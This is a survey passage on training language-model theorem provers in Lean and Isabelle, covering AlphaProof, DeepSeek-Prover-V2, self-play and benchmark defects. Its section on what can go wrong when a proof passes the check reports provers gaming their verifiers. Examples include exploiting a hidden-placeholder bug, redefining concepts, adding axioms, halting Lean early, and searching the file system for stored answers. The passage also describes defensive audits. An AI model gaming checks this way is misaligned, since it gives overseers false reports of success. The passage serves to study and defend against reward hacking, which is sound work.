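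Stepwise search has its clearest advantage in recovering from errors, because it can drop a bad tactic and keep the rest of the proof. First and colleagues gave Baldur a partial substitute by training a second model to repair failed proofs using Isabelle's error message. With the same total number of samples, the 8-billion-parameter model proved 36.3% of the theorems when half the samples were repairs and 34.8% when all were fresh attempts. A repair model that wasn't given the error message did no better than fresh attempts. Isabelle usually stops at the first error, in the opening lines of the proof, so its messages gave even the successful repair model little information about later mistakes.

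A stepwise prover can also learn from each tactic separately. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, noticed that the existing prover ReProver often failed because its tactics had syntax errors or didn't apply to the goal. They trained it with GRPO, but rewarded individual tactics. They penalized invalid tactics and scored valid ones according to how many goals remained. Version 1.5's reward, in contrast, is the same whether a proof fails on its first line or its last.

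### Version 2 and subgoals from a general model

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, returned to the idea of a sketch with gaps, now with language models in every role. Their procedure has three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, works on the theorem in ordinary language and then writes a Lean sketch. The sketch is a list of intermediate facts, each with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should be.
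2. A program turns each fact into a separate lemma, with the earlier facts as assumptions, and a prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove it.
3. If the small prover succeeds on all of them, the program inserts the proofs into the sketch and attaches DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

The team used only theorems that the small prover had failed to prove in one piece. This produced only hundreds of examples, but each one contained informal reasoning that led to a correct formal proof. The team first trained the final model, which also has 671 billion parameters, on these examples so that it would learn to write both the reasoning and the proof itself.

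The intermediate facts also served as practice problems. A sketch automatically breaks a hard theorem into lemmas that are usually easier but still relevant to it, which OpenAI had seen no obvious way to do. During this training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the validation half of miniF2F. Like Evariste's validation score, this figure comes from problems that the system tried repeatedly while it was learning.

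For reinforcement learning, the team again used GRPO, with 256 theorems per round, 32 attempts at each, and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, 16 times the limit for version 1.5. At first, the model's proofs often didn't follow its plans. The team added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas and reports that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps. Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not it follows a plan, so the penalty came from a judgment about what a good proof looks like.

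One of the paper's examples is a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad: find all integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The model derives that the quotient is less than 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 = 4, so it can only be 1, 2 or 3. It then checks these cases and finds the two solutions, (3, 5, 15) and (2, 4, 8). It restarts several calculations and makes mistakes. In one subcase, it gives (3q − 6)(4r − 8) as −47, when the correct value is 20. The subcase is impossible either way, because the product has to be at least 72. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a mistake like this affects the reward only if it carries over into the Lean code.

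DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of miniF2F-test with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. The team used a corrected version of the benchmark, which may account for a small part of the improvement. The model proved all 70 algebra problems that miniF2F-test takes from the MATH dataset, but only half of the 20 olympiad problems. On PutnamBench it solved 49 of 658 problems by the paper's count, although researchers later found invalid proofs among version 2's results.

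Ren and colleagues also compared formal and informal mathematics on 15 problems from the AIME, an American high school competition. DeepSeek-V3 worked in ordinary language and solved eight, with the most common of 16 answers to each problem taken as its final answer. Version 2 proved six in Lean. The tasks differed because version 2 was given the correct answer and had to prove it, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answer but could reach it by faulty reasoning.

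### Long reasoning before the proof

Version 2 can also write a Lean proof immediately, without reasoning first, and its developers trained a smaller model with the same two modes. Their results on miniF2F-test show how much the reasoning matters:

| Model size (parameters) | Reasons first? | Average tokens per attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | No | 443 | 68.0% | 75.0% |
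| 7 billion | Yes | 4,489 | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| 671 billion | No | 762 | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| 671 billion | Yes | 6,752 | 82.4% | 88.9% |

Reasoning before writing a proof helped the small model more than making it almost 100 times larger would have. It also made better use of computation, even though each attempt was about ten times as long. With reasoning, the large model proved 82.4% of the problems in 32 attempts each, writing about 216,000 tokens per problem. Without reasoning, it proved 78.3% in 8,192 attempts each, writing about 6.2 million tokens per problem. Some of this difference may come from training, because the reinforcement learning stage was designed for the reasoning mode.

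Even the 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning did far better than version 1.5, which was the same size and scored 60.2% with more than 12 times as many attempts. More practice statements, including the lemmas from sketches, probably explain much of the improvement.

Kimina-Prover, released the same month as version 2, also reasons at length before it writes the proof. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers built their training examples in the opposite direction, starting with finished formal proofs and the matching informal ones and having a general reasoning model reconstruct the thinking that might have led from one to the other. The 72-billion-parameter version proved 80.7% of miniF2F-test with 8,192 attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, from later in 2025, added self-correction, in which the model reads Lean's error messages and revises its proof. Baldur had needed a separate repair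 model for this and gained only 1.5 points.

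## How did AlphaProof get enough problems to learn from?

Google DeepMind collected about a million mathematics problems in ordinary language and had a language model translate them into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. When a problem was still too hard, it trained on machine-written variants of that problem. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

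### Why provers run out of problems

People have written few statements in formal languages. In 2022, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest formal libraries, took up 180 megabytes, less than 0.18% of the training data for OpenAI's code model Codex. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the AlphaProof project, says in *DeepMind's latest* that "the major difficulty of working with formal languages" is how little data there is.

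A prover also can't learn much from most of the statements it has. If it proves a statement every time, it has little more to learn from that statement, and if it always fails, it has no proof to train on. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports an example from LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 machine-translated problems. When the prover had proved 11.4% of them, it generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining 79,000. Only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000, so training on them had almost no effect.

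Some of the remaining statements were unprovable. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand and judged 13 to be unprovable, even though 16 of the 20 were accurate translations. In some cases the original problem had left out an assumption.

Polu and colleagues had to rely on 327 problems formalized by hand. They suggested in 2022 that a prover might keep improving as long as someone could supply statements of suitable difficulty, and mentioned machine translation as a possible source.

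### The first evidence from translated problems

A few months later, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They gave Codex a few problems with Isabelle translations as examples and asked it to translate others. One, from the 1987 IMO, was to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex correctly translated it into a statement that assumes such a function exists, with "False" as the conclusion to prove. This surprised the team because the web contains very little Isabelle code, and almost none of it has matching English text.

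Codex failed to translate a problem about a linear function because it used a nonexistent Isabelle term, `linear f`, instead of writing out what "linear" means. It succeeded once the examples included a problem about a line. It translated 38 of 150 randomly chosen competition problems perfectly (25.3%). The most common mistake was failing to match an informal phrase, such as "the greatest possible value", to the right Isabelle definition.

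The team then used such translations to train Thor, the prover that calls Sledgehammer. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were well-formed Isabelle statements. Thor proved 782 of these. After training on those proofs, it proved 1,011, and the team trained it again. Its score on miniF2F-test rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round and 35.2% after two.

If Codex's success rate on the 150 problems held for the larger set, about 70% of the well-formed statements differed from the original problem. Practising on them still helped, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare this with extra rounds of training on Isabelle's existing theorems, so some of the gain may have come from expert iteration itself. The translated problems also came from the training split of the MATH dataset, and miniF2F takes many of its problems from the test split.

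### From one million problems to 80 million statements

For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate informal problems into formal statements. The company's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), reports about one million informal problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper on AlphaProof, reports 80 million formal statements. That is about 80 statements per problem, so the collection is probably much less varied than its size suggests. It is still more than 100 times as large as the set of 712,073 statements that passed DeepSeek-Prover's filters.

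According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), the network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from the steps of human proofs in Mathlib. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a central program gave statements to many copies of the prover, which tried to prove or disprove them. Every success became training data.

The central program gave priority to statements that the prover had not yet solved or solved only some of the time. After many failed attempts at a statement, the program allowed a longer search. The prover therefore spent most of its time on statements near the limit of its ability, and nobody had to grade their difficulty in advance.

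In AlphaProof's AlphaZero-like search, the value function estimates how many more tactics a proof needs. Each tactic subtracts one point, and when a tactic produces several subgoals, only the longest branch counts. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the total is −8, which is −1 for the tactic that produced them and −7 for the longer branch. The search works first on the subgoal with the worst estimate, whereas HyperTree Proof Search follows all the subgoals of a tactic at once.

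AlphaProof's network is fairly small. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark paper that includes new AlphaProof runs, gives its size as 3 billion parameters, although Chen and Jiang say 30 billion. Training still took a lot of compute, tens of thousands of TPU-days according to Chen and Jiang.

### Why a mistranslation can still be good practice

Suppose the original problem is to prove that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive real number x. If the translator leaves out the word "positive", the statement becomes false, and the prover can practise finding a counterexample, such as x = −1. If the translator writes 1 instead of 2, the statement is weaker but still true, and the prover can practise proving an inequality, because the proof of the original still works.

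Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, so the reward is still correct when that statement mistranslates the original problem. The prover is just practising on a different problem. Hubert says in *DeepMind's latest* that there are "many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations".

Like DeepSeek-Prover, AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. The program that assigns statements favours unsolved ones, so if AlphaProof only looked for proofs, it would keep returning to false statements such as the version without "positive".

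Not every mistranslation is useful. A mistranslated problem with contradictory assumptions may have a one-line proof, and the prover would learn little from it except to look for contradictions. If a translator often made the same kind of mistake, the prover would spend a lot of time on problems unlike those it will later have to prove.

The translation does have to be right when somebody wants an answer to the original question, so people wrote the Lean versions of the 2024 olympiad problems by hand. Translation errors also cause trouble in benchmarks and in formal versions of open problems.

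### Practising on variants of one problem

Even after training on 80 million statements, AlphaProof can fail on a new olympiad problem however long it searches. Its developers addressed this with Test-Time RL, which lets the prover keep learning while it works on a single problem. According to Hubert and colleagues, a language model writes millions of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalizations, analogous problems and versions with slightly different assumptions. AlphaProof trains on these and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

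The first problem of the 2024 IMO illustrates why this can help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers.

An easy variant might be to prove that every even integer has this property. If α = 2k, the sum is k · n · (n + 1), which is a multiple of n. A harder variant might be to prove that 0 is the only number with the property in the range 0 ≤ α < 2. Together these nearly solve the original problem, because adding a suitable even integer moves any α into that range and changes the sum by a multiple of n.

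The prover earns no reward on the original problem until it solves all of it, but it can earn rewards on the variants much earlier. The variants give it easier versions of a hard problem, which OpenAI's 2022 system lacked.

Searching longer without this extra training brings a modest gain. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof, with Test-Time RL switched off, solved 43.1% of 100 formalized problems with known solutions using 1,000 rounds of search per attempt, and 48.7% using 16,000. AlphaProof Nexus, a later agent that combines AlphaProof with a general Gemini model, solved 66%.

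### The 2024 olympiad

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. Mathlib contains little of the plane geometry that olympiads use, so Google DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, for the geometry problem.

| Problem | Topic | Must find an answer before proving it? | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Yes | AlphaProof |
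| 2 | Number theory | Yes | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No | Neither |
| 4 | Geometry | No | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Yes | Neither |
| 6 | Algebra | Yes | AlphaProof |

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. The two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, and AlphaProof earned 21 of those 28. This was a silver-medal score, one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

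People translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers for it, according to a passage from the Nature paper that a reader quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean chat server. Gemini guessed correctly on all four problems that needed an answer, but AlphaProof failed to prove the guess for Problem 5.

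When the results came out, mathematicians wanted to know whether people had supplied the answers. In an earlier thread, Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, confirmed that they had not and added that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds."

Buzzard objected to the time the systems took. AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds, but some other solutions took up to three days, and he pointed out that the students would also have solved far more problems in that time. The score is therefore good evidence of which problems the systems could solve, but it doesn't show that they performed like a silver medallist under contest conditions.

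The contest was otherwise a good test. The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have memorized their solutions, and Lean checked every proof it found. But six problems are a small sample, and the result doesn't show how much the translated statements, the search and Test-Time RL each contributed, because AlphaProof used all of them.

AlphaProof's proofs suggest that it learned a lot from trial and error. Its solution to problem 2 starts with induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, before it has introduced any variables. It then solves the whole problem in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Floris van Doorn, who pointed this out in the 2024 thread, called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". Kim Morrison, another Lean user, thought they looked more like the work of an AlphaZero playing against Lean than of a Gemini that had read human proofs.

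Lean users disagreed about what the result meant for research. Buzzard was pessimistic because IMO problems need only a small set of techniques, while research mathematics needs many more. He mentioned proving the Riemann hypothesis as a possible next competition, then dismissed the idea as ridiculous. Morrison expected provers to become useful much sooner, by telling mathematicians whether a small lemma was true even if nobody could follow the proof.

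*Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof solved none of 100 open problems in a first run with a modest amount of computation. Other Lean systems have since surpassed AlphaProof's contest results. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO, and two other systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

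### Inventing problems instead of translating them

A prover can also get new problems from a model that makes them up. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) tested this on a small scale with a system that learned both to pose conjectures and to prove them, starting from scratch in a simplified formal setting. Over five rounds, its conjectures became steadily harder for the early versions of the prover.

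Dong and Ma's STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) applied this to Lean and Isabelle. One language model plays both roles. As the conjecturer, it receives a theorem, its proof, and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related statement. As the prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement it hasn't yet proved. Conjectures and LeanWorkbook statements get about equal shares of the computation.

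The difficult part was deciding which conjectures to reward. A conjecturer rewarded for stumping the prover could simply write false statements. In STP, a conjecture can become training data for the conjecturer only if the prover succeeds at least once but in no more than a quarter of its 32 attempts. The proof must also use the lemma given to the conjecturer. Another filter removes long, complicated statements that have short proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* points out that the conjecturer and prover cooperate, unlike the players in a game such as Go.

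In one example, the conjecturer started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It proposed that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but has a similar proof. Other conjectures were less natural. One states that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma think this conjecture could still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

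The conjectures gave the prover much more to learn from. It proved at least 47% of them, at a point in training when only 131 of its 2.5 million attempted proofs of LeanWorkbook statements were correct. The 47% counts conjectures rather than attempts, but even if only one of the 32 attempts at each proved conjecture was correct, about 1.5% of all attempts at the conjectures would have succeeded, roughly 280 times the rate on the LeanWorkbook statements.

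The main Lean run started from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%. That earlier result came from a different system, so the comparison isn't controlled. Dong and Ma also ran ordinary expert iteration with the same number of proof attempts, and STP again proved more.

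STP proved 65.0% of the problems in miniF2F-test with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after reinforcement learning. It scored 61.1% when the self-play left out the validation problems from miniF2F and a second benchmark. It solved only eight of the 644 problems in PutnamBench. Including the proofs of conjectures in the final round of training raised scores on miniF2F and the second benchmark by two or three percentage points, so training on these proofs helped with problems written by people.

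Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, but it can lose variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the starting theorems are diverse, and that training can become unstable as the data changes. To limit this clustering, Dong and Ma gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved LeanWorkbook statements. They also periodically retrained the model from its starting version on all the correct proofs found so far. STP therefore still relied on translated human problems, both as starting points for its conjectures and as a guide to their topics.

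## What can go wrong when a proof passes the check?

A passed check can mislead in three ways. The kernel can have a bug and accept an invalid proof. The software around the kernel can report success for a proof that the kernel never accepted, or for a different theorem. And the formal statement can differ from what people meant, so a valid proof proves the wrong thing. All three have happened. In the best-documented cases of a model gaming the check during training, the fault was in the software around the kernel.

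### Bugs in the kernel

The worst kind of kernel bug allows a proof of False, the statement that should have no proof. A prover could use such a bug to prove any statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaborative project in Lean, calls this a soundness bug. Deriving False from contradictory assumptions is not a soundness bug, because a correct kernel allows it.

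Several soundness bugs were found in Lean in 2026. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), version 4.32.1 fixed one that an OpenAI model had helped to find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI reported after using AI to attack the system. An OpenAI agent had used one of these three to produce two different proofs of False.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, cites a case in which Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof. Rechecking a proof with a second program therefore helps less if both programs accept the same invalid proofs.

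Lean's developers fixed the bugs in new releases. A repaired kernel can recheck old proofs quickly, so a bug doesn't leave lasting doubt about the library. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* also mentions the option of proving the kernel correct in another formal theory, but then someone has to trust that theory.

It took deliberate testing with AI to find these bugs, so ordinary proofs probably seldom run into them. Training a model with a reward for every accepted proof could make such cases more common, because the model would also be rewarded for proofs that exploit a bug.

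### Unfinished proofs that Lean reported as complete

Researchers rarely call the kernel directly. They usually send a proof to a program that runs Lean and reads its messages. If a proof still contains the placeholder `sorry`, Lean warns that it is unfinished. If there are no errors and no such warning, the program reports a pass.

Before version 4.20.0, Lean sometimes failed to warn that a proof was incomplete. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces this to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal. The tactic could leave an internal placeholder in the proof, and a second error could then suppress the warning. Lean reported success although no complete proof had passed the kernel.

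DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to use this fault during its normal reinforcement learning. A proof was rewarded if Lean reported success, so a false success received the same reward as a real one. Because GRPO gives more weight to rare successes, it strongly reinforces a trick that works on theorems the model can't otherwise prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs among DeepSeek's claimed results, one for miniF2F and two by the 7-billion-parameter model for PutnamBench. In July 2025, *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025), a paper on software for proof search, had pointed out errors of this kind in DeepSeek's proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026) note in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that DeepSeek's own technical report also describes the problem.

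Vamshi and Yang went on to measure how often it happens. They ran three provers on four benchmarks, using both plain whole-proof sampling and a tree search of their own. For every proof that compiled, they asked Lean which axioms it depended on. A hidden placeholder appears in that list as an extra axiom, even when the warning is missing. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had false proofs on PutnamBench:

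| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The tree search produced more false proofs than plain sampling, and also more real ones. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the solutions from plain sampling and 43% of those from the tree search. The search still scored well above plain sampling after the audit, but its unaudited score was 76% too high.

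These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which still has the fault. Benchmarks and proof servers often depend on a particular old version of Lean, so a fix can take a long time to reach the people who train and test provers.

### Cheating by changing the rest of the file

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a much larger case. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of the model's proofs that passed jumped. The team found that the model was cheating. Their reward program checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything else in the file.

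The team sorted the cheats into nine types. Some change what the theorem means without changing its text, for example by redefining divisibility so that every number divides every other. Others add an assumption, such as a new axiom or a contradictory condition that applies to the whole file. Still others interfere with Lean itself, by making it stop reading the file before it reaches the theorem or by switching off its protection against circular reasoning.

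To close these loopholes, the team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with the original problem. They then went back to step 80 and resumed training with the stricter reward. Afterwards they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

| Test | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
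| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Parser also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model scored almost perfectly on the old test, but 713 of its 999 accepted proofs failed the new one. It also wrote far fewer genuine proofs than the repaired model, so cheating had reduced its ability to prove theorems, or at least how often it used that ability. The repaired model still wrote 203 files that the old test would have wrongly accepted, although they no longer earned a reward.

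A model can get past a faulty check even if it wasn't trained on that check. Kripner and colleagues found that their prover had produced 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems. The Lean REPL, a program that passes commands to Lean, had accepted them because it didn't run the kernel's check on what the tactics produced. A proof search tries many candidates and stops when one passes, so it can stop at an incorrect proof that the check wrongly accepts. Kripner and colleagues avoided counting such proofs by checking every finished proof directly in Lean.

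*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running general-purpose models in a simple loop with Lean, reports another kind of shortcut. A model used its access to Lean to search the file system for a stored solution, but there was none.

### How the repairs work

Proofs in Lean normally rest on three standard axioms. A harness can list the axioms a proof depends on and reject any proof that uses others. This catches hidden placeholders, invented axioms and `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel check the computation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of False. When Moalla and colleagues screened the results of another system, AxProverBase, they removed 35 accepted proofs that used `native_decide`.

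The list of axioms doesn't show whether a submission proves the right theorem. Two public tools, SafeVerify and comparator, were built to check this. They compare the submitted theorem with the original statement, check the axioms, and run the proof through the kernel again. SafeVerify works on compiled files, where the definition behind each symbol is explicit, so it can detect a redefined divisibility sign even if the text looks the same. LongCat's parser works on source code and depends more on its developers having anticipated the trick.

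SafeVerify users must isolate the compilation themselves, while comparator includes a sandbox for it. Moalla and colleagues chose SafeVerify partly because it accepts a disproof as well as a proof. They compiled the original statement where the model couldn't reach it, and compiled each submission in a fresh sandbox without network access. The model could submit only its source file, not its own compiled output.

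| Fault | What closes it |
|---|---|
| Hidden placeholder or invented axiom | Listing the axioms |
| Reliance on compiled code | Listing the axioms |
| Changed theorem or redefined concept | Comparing the compiled statement with the original |
| Interference with Lean's messages | Isolated compilation, then a second run through the kernel |
| Kernel bug | A new release and rechecking with other kernels |
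| Statement that doesn't match the intended problem | No mechanical test |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider comparator an important step but not a complete solution. They also recommend using up-to-date versions of Lean and applying the strictest checks in the training reward as well as in the final evaluation. Otherwise, a prover trained on a loose check will spend part of its training learning to exploit the gaps in that check.

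### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Errors in formal statements are much more common than bugs in the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The tests produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Many warnings are false alarms and several versions contain the same problems, so these numbers aren't an error rate.

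Exactly half of the 398 certified defects concern axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. If a file declares a statement as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom. Many of the other warnings come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives every expression a value. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. A translator who forgets this can easily change a problem's meaning.

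Some errors come from the source problem. One ProverBench problem asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. If u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the standard solution is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem as written swaps x and u, giving x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. This fails for the solution x = 0, y = 1. There u = 1, so the left side is √3, or about 1.73, which falls between the consecutive powers 1 and 3.73. The Lean version copied this error and also left out the condition u = y − 2x.

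Defects in a benchmark's formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover solved two, after neither had solved any of the originals. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some formal statements were weaker than the original problems, and provers' scores fell after people repaired those statements.

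Research problems are harder to state correctly because nobody has a proof to test the statement against. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 incorrect statements. In almost half of them, the translator had misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a condition. In about a third, the translator had overlooked how Lean represents something. For example, one definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But a polynomial in Lean has a coefficient for every natural number, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

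The maintainers also audited the 100 solved problems they use for testing and found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Only three of these were weaker than the intended claim and could have given a prover undeserved credit. Four were unprovable, and the other seven were reasonable problems at least as hard as the intended ones.

Moalla and colleagues found more errors when they ran their system on 236 targets from the collection that were listed as open. It settled eight of them. For several others it produced a short disproof, which is suspicious for a problem that has resisted mathematicians for decades. One of these problems was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces. The formal statement left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally include this in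 the definition of a manifold. Without it, some spaces have the same overall shape as a sphere, in the loose sense the conjecture uses, but are not spheres. The disproof was valid for the formal statement but had no bearing on the real conjecture. Someone else has since added the missing condition to the collection, together with a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

A proof can also pass the check without solving the problem when the prover supplies the answer itself. If a problem asks for the largest size of a certain kind of set, the prover could define the answer as "the largest size of such a set". The proof would then be trivial, and Lean would accept it even though the answer is useless. Moalla and colleagues fixed the answers in advance where they could and excluded some of the remaining problems.

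An odd definition can change a theorem's meaning if the theorem's statement depends on it. If the definition appears only inside the proof, it can at most mislead a reader. A condition that is always true doesn't help prove later steps, and the kernel still checks each of them. After the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, a critic, Nielsen, noticed that a condition meant to express a geometric property was defined as "True", and concluded that the archive of 175,187 files proved only a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) rebuts this by tracing the condition through the compiled proof.

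### Can anyone certify a translation?

A checker verifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot verify that the statement matches what the mathematician meant, because that meaning is not a formal object. Writing the meaning down in Lean would only produce a second formal statement, which might also be wrong. Lean can prove that two independent translations are equivalent, which is good evidence that they are faithful, but both translators may have misread the source in the same way.

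Language models can read both versions, and several groups have tried using them as judges. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It can help decide which problems people should review, but it is far too unreliable to certify that a problem is free of errors.

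LongCat's developers had two language models vote on whether a translation was faithful. They report that their model translated 100% of the problems in miniF2F-test within eight attempts. But the same kind of judge had filtered the model's training data, so the score may partly reflect what those judges accept.

A model's review of its own work can also fail. *AI4SLT* (2026), a paper on formalizing statistical learning theory, describes three incorrect statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking a statement when attempts to prove it repeatedly fail.

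*Formal Conjectures* checks its statements more indirectly. Its contributors test each new definition by proving simple facts about it, such as that it gives the expected result in an easy case. About 36% of the collection consists of such tests and other supporting facts. AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect what it finds. This catches statements that are false or too easy, but a wrong statement about as hard as the intended one can go unnoticed for a long time.

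### Exact verifiers compared with learned judges

Provers trained by reinforcement learning sometimes exploit loopholes in the checker, as in the DeepSeek case, but not always. Vamshi and Yang found no hidden placeholders in the successful proofs of Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover, although both ran on the same faulty version of Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the DeepSeek case that such provers will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Still, if provers can exploit an exact verifier, one would expect a learned judge to fare worse.

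The faults were also easy to repair. Once LongCat's developers had a stricter test, they could regrade old proofs automatically and count the false ones. Vamshi and Yang did the same for every successful proof in their experiments without needing to understand the mathematics. By contrast, when a learned judge turns out to be wrong, someone usually has to collect new human judgments to find out how often it errs, and the improved judge will have unknown errors of its own.

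The record for proofs is mostly encouraging, though faults were harder to notice than to fix. A jump in the pass rate alerted LongCat's team. DeepSeek's model used its trick so rarely that false proofs ended up in the published results. Listing the axioms each proof relied on would have exposed them with almost no extra work.

The kernel checks proofs exactly, but there is no exact test of whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Developers who train on machine-translated problems usually rely on a learned judge to check the translations. That may be good enough for practice problems, but not for a claim to have solved a famous one. When a system settles an open problem in *Formal Conjectures*, people therefore check that the statement is the intended one, even after the kernel has accepted the proof.

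## How much can a model learn from a bare pass or fail?

A checker that grades a finished proof returns a single bit, however long the proof is. A proof that fails only because of a mistyped theorem name gets the same 0 as meaningless text. The bit carries less information when the result is predictable. If a model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts, each verdict carries only about 0.14 bits of information on average, because almost every attempt fails.

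Models have learned a lot from bare pass-or-fail verdicts, mainly by practising on theorems they can already prove some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets a model prove theorems it previously could not prove at all.

### Groups of attempts that teach nothing

GRPO scores each proof against the average of its group, so a theorem adds nothing to the update if all attempts at it fail or all pass. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn from.

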